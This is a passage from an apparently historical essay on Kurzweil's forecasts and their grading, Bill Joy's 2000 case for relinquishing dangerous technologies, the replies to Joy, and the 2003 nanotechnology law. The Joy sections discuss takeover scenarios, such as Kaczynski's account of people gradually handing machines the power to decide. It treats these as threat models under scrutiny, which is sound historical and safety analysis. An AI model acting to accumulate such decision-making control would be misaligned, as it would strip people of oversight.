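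Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only the 2001 essay and did not address the book's arguments. The book's figures suggest an answer. The human genetic code contains about six billion bits before compression, far too few to list the brain's connections, which Kurzweil puts at a hundred trillion. Genes must therefore supply rules for growing the brain, and much of the variation that Allen and Greaves described must come from growth and learning. An engineer who found the rules would not have to catalogue every variation.

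This weakens the objection without removing it. A short set of rules can be very hard to work out from its results, and six billion bits are still a lot to decipher. Neither side had good measurements of how fast neuroscience was advancing, so the dispute depended on which analogy one preferred. It also mattered less than either side expected, because the builders of the large neural networks of the 2020s did not need a detailed understanding of the brain. Those networks belong to the third of Allen and Greaves's routes.

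Two AI researchers also debated Kurzweil's case in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Drew McDermott of Yale criticised it in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), and Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general machine intelligence, replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). By Goertzel's account, McDermott argued against a Singularity in which AI repeatedly improves itself. Goertzel found those arguments unconvincing. He praised Kurzweil for working out one plausible future, in which human-level AI first comes from imitating the brain, but thought it might instead come first from programs that learn in virtual worlds and think quite unlike people.

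### The bet and the gradings

Unlike the other technologists, Kurzweil put money on his forecast. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, human judges exchange text messages with a computer and a person and try to tell which is which. Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002) was the first entry in the Long Now Foundation's register of long-term wagers. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

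In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Accepting the claim would have helped Kurzweil, but he posted a transcript of his conversation with the program and found it lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a genuine success. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, have given an 85 per cent chance that an AI will pass the bet's version of the test before 2030.

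Kurzweil's many smaller predictions have received very different scores depending on who graded them. He graded his 1999 predictions for 2009 himself, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports the result of an earlier count he made. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent grading in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He broke the predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on the forums LessWrong and Reddit. Nine of the eighteen people who offered took part, and one of them graded every statement. A separate group graded the statements through Youtopia, a site that awarded points for volunteer work.

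| Graders | Statements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 | 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct" |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct, 3 wrong |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% of assessments true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |

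Kurzweil rated 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 as correct or "essentially correct". Some in the second group had not yet come true, but they seemed to him only a few years away, and he thought that was close enough because he had made his predictions by decade. But a ten-year forecast that comes true three years late is still off by 30 per cent.

He also read his own words generously. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their shirts. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. These readings are not absurd, but few people who read the book in 1999 would have taken the clothing prediction to mean a phone in a pocket.

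How graders divide up the text also affects the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so a safe guess offset an ambitious failure. Many of the predictions also depended on the same few trends in computing, so many could succeed or fail together.

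Reviewers outside these groups were just as critical. Alex Knapp found most of the 2009 predictions wrong in a review for *Forbes*, as The New Atlantis reported. The predictions included continued economic expansion in 2009, which turned out to be a year of deep recession. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the predictions as one of five case studies in how to judge forecasts about AI.

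Armstrong concluded in 2013 that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". This seems fair. Many of the predictions were quite specific, and even a score of 30 per cent beats random guessing, though nobody knows how well another informed person would have done in 1999.

The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Armstrong (2020), in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, reported that volunteers judged more than half of them strongly wrong. Kurzweil had written in 2001 that people tend to expect too much in the short term and too little in the long term because they overlook exponential growth, but his own predictions expected too much in the long term. A reader who looked through the 2019 list noted that he had overestimated progress in hardware and biology, including computer chips made of nanotubes, but had done much better on software such as speech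 recognition and translation. This pattern is consistent with his career in speech recognition, but it counts against a method that starts from hardware trends.

This record is little help in judging Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 and 2045. Success or failure in predicting portable computers doesn't show whether machines were about to match people.

### What he did with the dates

Kurzweil began forecasting to time his own technology projects, and as late as 2010 he described this as the main use of the law in his career. He and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis set up Singularity University in California to teach students to understand and master exponentially improving technologies. It charged $15,000 for nine-day executive courses and $25,000 for ten-week graduate courses. In December 2012 Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language.

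Kurzweil defended Bill Joy's warnings against a panellist who thought self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, but he rejected Joy's remedy of giving up research. His 2005 book has a chapter on the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with a section on protection from unfriendly AI. He also believed that government regulation had had no measurable effect on his trends, and that only a worldwide totalitarian state would stop them. When a former White House adviser warned that most Americans would insist on a say before an elite uploaded itself into cyberspace, Kurzweil replied that people with enhanced intelligence would win that argument because they "will be far better debaters".

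## Bill Joy: the case for giving up dangerous technologies

Bill Joy traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, after both men had spoken at a technology conference. Kurzweil joined Joy and the philosopher John Searle there and resumed an argument that he and Searle had begun on stage. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. But a robot doesn't have to be conscious to displace someone. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record of building what he imagined. Joy (2000) told this story in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* and concluded that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

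Joy was an insider in computing but had never worked on AI. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011), he recalled studying at Michigan and Berkeley before helping to start Sun in 1982. At Berkeley he led the design of a version of Unix that became the standard in universities. Dixon's *Our Technological Future* (2000) notes that from 1997 he co-chaired the committee that advised the American president on information technology. Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) reports that he had last attracted significant press attention in 1998, when he was promoting Jini, Sun's new networking technology. He wrote that in all his years of designing software and processors, he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine.

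### The passage in Kurzweil's book

Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to read before it came out. Joy felt sure Kurzweil was understating the dangers. He was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil quoted. Its author supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people, and considers two cases.

In the first case, people let the machines make their own decisions. People hand over one decision after another because the machines get better results, until society is too complicated for anyone to take the decisions back. Switching the machines off would then "amount to suicide", even though nobody gave up power on purpose and the machines never seized it. In the second case, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. A ruthless elite may exterminate everybody else, while a kind one may look after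 the masses and engineer them to be content, like domestic animals.

Kurzweil's book reveals only on the next page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over seventeen years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He started handing the book to friends and watching their reactions when they found out who had written the passage. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported in March that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had already seized on Joy's use of the quotation.

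Kaczynski's first case is machine supremacy in the full sense, because the machines end up with the power to decide. It involves no accident or malice. Each handover of decisions looks sensible to the people who make it, so they would find it hard to know where to stop.

Joy found more material to share with his friends in Moravec's *Robot*, including a passage comparing people to South American marsupials. He then flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, the co-founder of Thinking Machines, whose knowledge of science he respected more than anyone else's. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This is quite plausible as a prediction about Kurzweil's idea that people will merge with robots, which Hillis was discussing. But it doesn't answer Kaczynski's first case, in which people lose control by getting used to gradual changes.

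### The argument for relinquishment

Joy wondered why he had not worried earlier, and why so few others did. He thought people had become so used to scientific breakthroughs that they had missed what was different about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated to GNR. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots could all copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but one self-copying device can become many.
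2. Making them will take knowledge, and no rare materials or large plants. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause destruction that once required a state.
3. Companies are developing them for profit and in competition with one another. Nobody makes money by publicising the dangers.
4. People cannot build adequate defences in time.
5. The only realistic course left is relinquishment, which means limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

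The second step explains why Joy thought the new technologies more dangerous than nuclear weapons. If 10,000 groups could release such a device, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, by accident or on purpose, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If only ten governments had the ability, each with the same one in 10,000 chance of using it, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent.

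Joy defended the fourth step mainly with examples from missiles and nanotechnology. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that even expensive local defences against nuclear missiles would let a few per cent through. A defence like that would be little use against something that can multiply from one survivor. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the living world, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous ones. Joy objected that it could malfunction and attack the living world itself. He ruled out technical protection against intelligent machines in just two sentences, which also covered genetics, saying that similar difficulties applied and that any defence would be at least as dangerous as the threat.

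He also considered escape into space, and rejected it because most people would have to stay behind and the dangers might follow the rest.

Joy chose relinquishment because he thought the alternatives would fail, but he did not show that it would work any better. If knowledge alone is enough to build these technologies and can "be freely copied", as he wrote, then a ban is hard to enforce for the same reason that the technologies are dangerous. Joy knew relinquishment would be difficult but thought the alternative was worse. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 per cent, and Kurzweil's belief that people had "a better than even chance of making it through". Neither figure was a measurement, and Kurzweil offered his as an optimist's opinion.

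### Robots, genes and nanotechnology

Joy gives robotics the least space when he discusses the three technologies in turn, although the essay's opening is nearly all about robots and many people remember the whole essay that way.

| Technology | Paragraphs | What Joy feared | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 4 | Robots that make improved copies of themselves replace people, and people who move their minds into machines lose their humanity | Possible by 2030 |
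| Genetics | 8 | An engineered plague that an army, a terrorist or an accident releases | Already far along, with about 50 modified crops approved in the United States |
| Nanotechnology | 14 | "Gray goo", a mass of tiny machines that copy themselves until they destroy the living world | Key breakthrough quite likely within 20 years |

Joy thought the three technologies had self-replication in common, but it suits the robots least. An engineered germ is dangerous because it spreads, whereas the machines in Kaczynski's first case could gain control of a society without copying themselves, because people would install them. Joy treated robots mainly as another thing that might multiply, and did not develop the danger that had first disturbed him.

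Joy's date for the robots depended on hardware. Until 1999 he had expected computers to stop improving at the rate of Moore's law in about 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that engineers could now build circuits from single molecules. Joy concluded that the improvement could last another thirty years, and that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That requires about twenty doublings in power, or one every eighteen months. According to Dixon, the newest processors were just passing a billion operations a second, so Joy's machine would perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is ten times Moravec's estimate for a human brain and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. At the same rate of improvement, computers would reach Kurzweil's figure six or seven years later.

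The same news from Hasslacher also changed Joy's mind about nanotechnology. He had been thinking about its ethics since at least 1989, when he raised them at a conference, and he used to give people a joke homework assignment to design a nanotechnological vampire, with extra credit for an antidote. Physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon. Two of his three dangers therefore became urgent because of one development in electronics, and he would have had to reconsider both if it failed.

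Joy concluded as quickly as Moravec had that enough computing power would lead to an intelligent robot, though his own career gave him reason to hesitate. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and thought they were "not nearly there yet". He reasonably took this as a sign that an intelligent machine would be likely to go wrong. It was also a reason to doubt that the software would be ready by 2030, but he did not discuss that.

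### What Joy asked for

Joy asked for much more than the other four, and most of it was political:

- Governments should verify that nobody is developing the forbidden technologies. He wanted a system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets in return.
- Scientists and engineers should adopt a strong code of conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath that doctors take.
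- They should also be willing to blow the whistle, even at high personal cost.
- The American Academy of Arts and Sciences should take up the subject as an extension of its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957.
- The nuclear powers should get rid of all but about 100 of their weapons. This would remove one extinction threat and help people form a habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

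Joy's best precedent was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which it made alone and without conditions. Treaties followed that banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The example shows that a powerful country can give up a weapon that others could easily copy. But the 1972 treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme after signing it. The treaty also covered weapons that hardly any company wanted to sell. Joy acknowledged that the new technologies had obvious commercial uses and would be harder to police, and that inspections would mean giving up some privacy and freedom.

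He also did not specify what people should give up. He hoped humanity would first agree on what it wanted, and "then we might understand what we can and should relinquish". In genetics, it is fairly easy to think of candidates, such as methods for making a germ more contagious. It is much harder in robotics, because faster processors, better robot maps and speech recognition all had ordinary uses, and any of them might have contributed to a machine that replaced people. Joy suspected his own work might contribute too. He carried on with it, though he wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous.

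Joy did not ask for any technical research in AI, though his history of the atomic bomb includes an example of the kind he might have requested. Edward Teller, a physicist on the bomb project, had calculated that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation before the first test put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. A comparable problem for robotics would have been whether a machine that redesigns itself will keep to its original purpose. Joy instead drew the lesson that such projects gain momentum. The physicists had started because they feared a German bomb, but they kept going after Germany's defeat. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that the Americans dropped the bomb because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

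Joy's job was closer to technical safety than anything he proposed. He worked on making software more reliable, and believed this would make the world safer. But he presented this work as a matter for his own conscience and did not suggest that anyone study the reliability of machines as intelligent as people.

### The replies

*Wired*'s editors described an "overwhelming outpouring of intelligence and energy" from readers in that July's letters page, *Rants & Raves* (2000). By October Joy was giving talks or publishing follow-up articles at least once a week, according to Dixon, and people were comparing his essay to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. But Virginia Postrel, in *Joy, to the World*, attributed the attention to *Wired*'s genius for publicity and Joy's celebrity.

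John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, published the most developed reply. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision, arguing that he saw technology rushing towards society but overlooked the social forces that could slow it. In the 1950s, forecasters had expected a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified food had also seemed unstoppable until, within about a year, consumers boycotted it and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

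They returned to the subject at greater length the next year. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, compared Joy to Thomas Malthus, the economist who calculated that by 2000 the population would have grown 256 times and the food supply only nine times. Population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. They also argued that nothing copies itself in isolation:

- An artificial replicator needs a carefully controlled environment, and people can control that environment.
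- A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs.
- Human hosts, unlike the native seaweeds that an invading species crowds out, can organise against it.

Brown and Duguid accepted that people might do terrible damage with these technologies. But they thought terrible damage was very different from the end of society, and that overestimating a threat also does harm. Malthus's figures had helped to justify harsh laws against the poor, and exaggerated fears might lead people to treat civil liberties as a luxury they could give up.

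This is a strong reply to the gray goo scenario, which assumed that a device nobody knew how to build would survive in the wild. It is weaker on plagues, because self-replicating pathogens already exist. Brown and Duguid's main examples are also limited to technologies whose failures society could survive and learn from. People turned against nuclear power, for instance, partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Joy had anticipated this problem when he wrote that, with these technologies, "to do the right thing only at last may be to lose the chance". Brown and Duguid acknowledged that warnings like his are part of how society slows technologies down, and thanked him for raising the alarm.

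Their argument about robots relied more on what machines could not yet do. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. These observations were reasonable in 2000, but they described the technology of the time, and the large language models of the 2020s have made much of what was said about language outdated. They also reported that experts at a conference called Humanoids 2000 had rated the possibility that robots will "eventually displace human beings" at zero on a scale from zero to five, which is a remarkably confident answer given that the question had no time limit.

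Brown and Duguid's deeper objection was that robots have no social existence and will be no threat until they can, for instance, "survive a committee meeting" or pass a law. But the machines Kaczynski described don't need a society of their own. In his first case, human companies and governments hand over the decisions because they benefit from doing so, so the institutions that Brown and Duguid relied on to slow the process would speed it up.

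Kurzweil agreed with Joy about much of the danger. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that he shared Joy's concerns about self-replication, although people often paired them as optimist and pessimist. He was criticising Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, who also rejected giving up dangerous technologies, but because he thought faster chips would not necessarily become smarter or copy themselves. Kurzweil called this shortsighted. He had different reasons, and argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that giving up whole fields would deny people cures for terrible diseases and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He was willing to accept narrower limits on particular dangerous designs.

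Kurzweil's point about underground work is the best argument against Joy's remedy. In the example of the 10,000 groups, a ban that stopped nine in ten would leave 1,000, and the chance of a disaster would fall from 63 per cent to about 10. But if the groups that ignore the ban are also the most reckless, each ten times as likely as the average group to cause a disaster, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 63 per cent again. The ban would then not reduce the risk, and it might stop the people who would have worked on a cure. Whether this would happen depends on who obeys and on whether the others can manage without open research to copy from, and neither man had evidence about that.

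Sid Karin, who directed a national partnership for advanced computing, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but was glad that he had spoken up. He asked why Joy had singled out three technologies when their own field, computing, had already raised hard moral questions. Vets were implanting identity chips in pets, so people might soon have to decide whether to implant them in children. (Joy's inspections would have added to the privacy problem, as he more or less admitted.) Karin wanted scientists to explain the benefits of their work as well as the dangers, and thought they had a duty not to leave the future to politicians and professional ethicists. His position is close to Joy's request for a code of conduct, but it does not include relinquishing any technologies.

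In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Tihamer Toth-Fejel (2000) expected people to "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes". He meant this to be hopeful, but Joy thought some kinds of accident could not be allowed to happen even once.

### Joy after the essay

Joy left Sun in September 2003. He was no less worried in a *Wired* interview that year, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), where he talked about greedy markets and reckless science. He later invested in clean technology at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. In *Bill Joy At TED*, Danaylov (2010) summed up one of his talks with the line that we can't pick the future but can steer it, a much milder position than relinquishment.

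After Google bought the AI company DeepMind, the journalist Steven Levy asked Joy whether AI was a threat to humanity. "Funny, I wrote about that a long time ago," Joy replied, in an interview reprinted in Afflictor's *The City Becomes A Simulation Of Itself*. When Levy asked where he stood now, Joy turned to biology, saying that the really dangerous nanotechnology at that point was genetic. His essay had similarly moved from robots to plagues and gray goo.

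Others still argue about the essay. In April 2024 James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, suggested that its publication might mark the moment when Americans turned from optimism to pessimism about technology. Joy himself appears to have said little in public about the dangers of AI between 2023 and 2026. He gave a talk at Berkeley on fifty years of computing, from 1975 to 2025 "and beyond". The abstract in *50 Years of Advancements*, the announcement by CSGE, a group of Berkeley computer science entrepreneurs, lists managing technology, climate change and the future of AI computing among his subjects. It credits him with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and identifies him as an investor in a company called Nodra.AI.

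## What followed Joy's warning in genetics, nanotechnology and AI

In the ten years after Joy's essay, no government gave up any of his three technologies. By 2010, public money was funding research on the risks of genetics and nanotechnology, but almost none was going to research on the risks of advanced AI. Comparing the three gives only a rough test of why some warnings lead to research, because the fields were in very different positions when Joy wrote.

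| Technology | In place in 2000 | Added by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Federal guidelines and a review committee for gene splicing; an ethics budget in the Human Genome Project; professional bioethicists | Tighter control of laboratories that hold dangerous germs; a federal advisory board on the misuse of biology; guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Nanotechnology | A new federal initiative with a theme for ethical and social questions; the private Foresight Institute | A 2003 Act requiring research on social and ethical concerns; tens of millions of dollars a year for health and environmental studies; two university centres on nanotechnology in society |
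| AI | No public body for the risks of advanced AI | A clause in the nanotechnology Act; a few small groups with private money |

### Genetics

Geneticists began to worry a quarter of a century before Joy did. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines the next year, and a standing committee reviewed the riskier proposals.

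This was a small, temporary case of relinquishment, and it worked partly because the biologists could name the experiments they were giving up. The funder could also enforce its rules simply by withholding grants.

The Human Genome Project later added a regular budget for ethics. Kurzweil testified to Congress that 3 to 5 per cent of the project's money went to ethical, legal and social questions (House Committee on Science, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). Bioethics was already a profession by then, so there were people ready to use the money.

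The new measures after 2000 had obvious causes other than Joy's essay. In early 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus far deadlier by adding a single gene. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The next year, scientists in New York announced that they had built a working poliovirus from mail-order DNA. Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that hold dangerous germs in 2002, and the government announced its advisory board on the misuse of biology in 2004. In 2010 the health department asked companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. Some of these measures resembled Joy's proposals, but they would probably have been adopted without him.

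### A nanotechnology initiative older than the essay

In 2000 the United States became the first country to set up a formal national nanotechnology initiative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). President Clinton announced it in January, and the plan his administration published in February listed ethical, legal and social implications among the themes to fund. Joy's essay was published in March, so it can't explain that theme. The Human Genome Project is a more likely model, since it had used almost the same phrase.

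Research on the societal implications of nanotechnology was slow to start. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) held a workshop on the subject in September 2000 and published the results in March 2001. The participants wanted social and economic research at NSF-sponsored nanotechnology centres. The NSF invited proposals on the subject for fiscal year 2001 but received few and funded none.

A National Academy of Sciences review in 2002, which the House Committee on Science quoted at length, blamed the way the NSF had set up the competition:

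- The NSF gave none of its nanotechnology money to its own social science directorate.
- Social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers, in a call for proposals written mainly for physicists and engineers.
- They could instead join a bid for a large centre, but there the study of societal implications was only one of six optional activities. Nearly every applicant offered something educational, and very few offered social science.
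- The committees that judged the bids for centres had no social scientists on them.

The reviewers thought the NSF had acted in good faith. The failure shows that an invitation achieves little when the people who might accept it have no panel to judge their work and no colleagues involved. By 2003 the NSF required new nanotechnology fabrication centres to include a societal component and had brought its social science directorate into the process.

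### Kurzweil before Congress

The House Science Committee held its hearing on 9 April 2003, while considering a bill to put the initiative into law. Its staff wrote in the briefing paper that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction, but that his article "did energize a debate". They added that Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of intelligent, self-copying nanoscale robots, had brought Joy's concerns to a wider public. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said that he did not share the fear of gray goo and worried more that the debate would turn into goo.

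Kurzweil argued against Joy by name in his written testimony. According to his models, technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a part one micrometre across in 2003 would be about 32 nanometres across by 2023, well below the usual 100-nanometre limit for nanotechnology. He concluded that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s, so nobody could give it up without giving up technology in general.

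This is a good argument against banning everything very small. But Joy mainly feared machines that copy themselves, and a ban on those would not affect most small things. Kurzweil's partial reply was that engineers who build with single molecules would need some form of self-replication to produce anything large enough to use.

He also offered computer viruses as a test case. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences had kept the damage to a nuisance in an unregulated industry. He expected people to respond far more seriously to a self-copying threat that could kill. Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, objected that computer viruses stay inside computer systems, whereas nanotechnology would enter human bodies and the environment. People defending computers have also had decades of failures to learn from, and Joy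 doubted that a lethal replicator would allow them that chance.

Kurzweil thought engineered germs were the more immediate danger and wanted much more money for defences against them. He also recommended that 3 to 5 per cent of nanotechnology funding go to ethical and social research, as in the genome project.

Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, supported the same figure, guessing that less than 1 per cent of the nearly $1 billion going to nanotechnology that year was for studying its social, ethical and environmental effects. The Environmental Protection Agency received over a hundred proposals when it asked for work on applications of nanotechnology, but only a handful when it asked for studies of environmental harm, for which the awards were much smaller. Colvin wanted the money to go to studying particles that people were already using, such as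 the nanoscale ceramics in sunscreen. She doubted that self-replicating machines would work and thought forecasts thirty years ahead were too uncertain to study with much accuracy.

Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, disagreed about the long term. She had co-founded the institute in 1986 to prepare for molecular manufacturing, in which factories of molecular machines would build products with every atom in its planned place. The institute had already drafted safety rules for it. Peterson asked Congress to have unbiased physicists decide whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Until they did, she argued, nobody would fund a serious project to build it or carry out an effective study of its consequences. Research on the dangers of Joy's robots faced the same problem, because people who doubted that the robots were possible saw no reason to fund it.

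Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, raised the subject of AI. He compared a future machine intelligence to the first Cro-Magnons meeting the Neanderthals, and wondered whether it would be humanity's offspring or competitor. He asked each witness how long nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence greater than any known human's, and told them not to worry because the committee would forget their answers within a decade.

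Three of the four witnesses told a committee of Congress that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive within half a century, but nobody asked what the government should do about it. Kurzweil expected it in 26 years, or 2029, Peterson in 25 to 30 years, and Colvin in 45 years, or 2048. Winner said he hoped it would never happen and asked why the public should pay to create its own successors.

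### From the House bill to the Act

About three weeks later the committee adopted Sherman's amendment, which made the "possible development of nonhuman intelligence" part of the required research on societal and ethical concerns. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* and SpaceNews both listed the amendment among the changes to the bill. Sherman had cited Kurzweil's writing when he asked his question, so the AI language probably came more from Kurzweil than from Joy.

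The House Committee on Science published its version in *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). Several passages had changed by the time President Bush signed Congress's final version, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), into law in December.

| Subject | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine minds, in the research on societal concerns | "Nonhuman intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |
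| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing, with an estimated date and a research agenda if feasible | "Molecular self-assembly" |
| Safety study | "Safe nanotechnology", within six years | "Responsible development", in a review due by June 2005 |
| Topics of the safety study | Seven, including self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI | Six, still including both |

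The wording on AI became more explicit, while the study Peterson had wanted nearly disappeared. Chemists already knew that self-assembly worked, with molecules arranging themselves as they do in a cell membrane. Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) complained that Congress had left out molecular manufacturing, and with it any chance to investigate its promise and danger.

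The Act's AI clause was also narrower than it looks. Congress asked about the use of nanotechnology in developing AI, which mostly means better hardware. That made sense if, as Joy and Kurzweil believed, molecular electronics would supply the computing power for machine minds. But research on how to control such a mind would have been software work, at the edge of the Act or outside it.

Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. It did not reserve a share for societal research, though 3 per cent would have come to about $110 million. Winner did better with his own proposal. He had asked for panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, to hear evidence on nanotechnology and give advice, and the Act includes citizens' panels among the ways to gather public opinion. (The idea was not new. As NetFuture noted, the Loka Institute had been advocating such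 panels for years.)

### What the National Research Council answered

The safety study went to the National Research Council, which copied all six topics into its committee's instructions. The committee held a workshop in March 2005 and published its report, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. It defined responsible development as balancing a technology's benefits against its harms. Although Congress had asked about self-replicating machines and AI, the committee focused on current research into the health, safety and environmental effects of particles.

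The committee searched the medical literature and found about a hundred papers on incidental particles such as soot for every one on engineered nanomaterials. In two studies, researchers had put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats and found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary carbon black, so small size alone did not explain the harm. But they had used nanotubes made in different ways, with different metal impurities, so the results were hard to compare. The committee concluded that very little was known about the risks, and that learning more would first require better ways to measure and classify the materials.

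These problems were easy to turn into research. A toxicologist could buy the material, expose a rat to it and publish the result, and another laboratory could repeat the test. The government planned to spend $38.5 million on such work in 2006, roughly 4 per cent of the initiative's budget, within the range that Colvin and Kurzweil had recommended. In 2005 the NSF also funded two centres to study nanotechnology in society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara.

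In its feasibility study, the committee considered not only self-assembly but also molecular manufacturing, a more ambitious idea. It found that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would perform, which left Peterson's question open, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

British scientists had taken a similar approach. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended an interdisciplinary programme on the toxicity of nanomaterials, and discussed gray goo in an annex. According to the National Research Council, the British government at first agreed that more research was needed but did not plan any, then published a list of gaps in the evidence in December 2005.

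Nanotechnology therefore got a research programme, but on a different danger from the one Joy had described. His replicators received little more study than his robots did. Unlike AI, nanotechnology also had a smaller, more immediate danger under the same name, which researchers could start studying at once.

### Joy's share of the credit

The committee's staff credited Joy with energising a debate, but not with the initiative, its ethics theme or the toxicology. The initiative predated his essay. He may have helped to put self-replicating machines on the safety study's list of topics, but the Foresight Institute had been raising that subject since the 1980s, and its president testified.

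The dispute over genetically modified food probably mattered more. European shoppers and governments had rejected American crops, and in 2002 Zambia refused genetically modified maize even during a famine. Kurzweil, Colvin and Winner all raised the subject at the hearing, as did several members of the committee. Kurzweil blamed activists, while Winner blamed companies for ignoring the public until it was too late. But they agreed that distrust could ruin an industry, and that studying the risks early might prevent it. In their analysis of the Act, Fisher and Mahajan likewise attributed its unusual requirements for societal research to a growing awareness that public concerns can affect whether people adopt a technology.

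This motive helped get research funded, but it also influenced what people expected from the research. Nick Smith, a Republican from Michigan, wanted the public to "take comfort in knowing the products have been thoroughly tested and proved safe", which assumes that the tests will find them safe. Colvin warned the committee that asbestos and the pesticide DDT had led to lawsuits and heavy costs. A company can want to know about such risks purely out of self-interest.

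In 2003 AI gave officials much less to worry about. Few customers knew they were using it, no country was refusing to import it, and a machine that exceeded human ability was not a product anyone could boycott. There was also no new federal AI initiative to which Congress could add an ethics budget.

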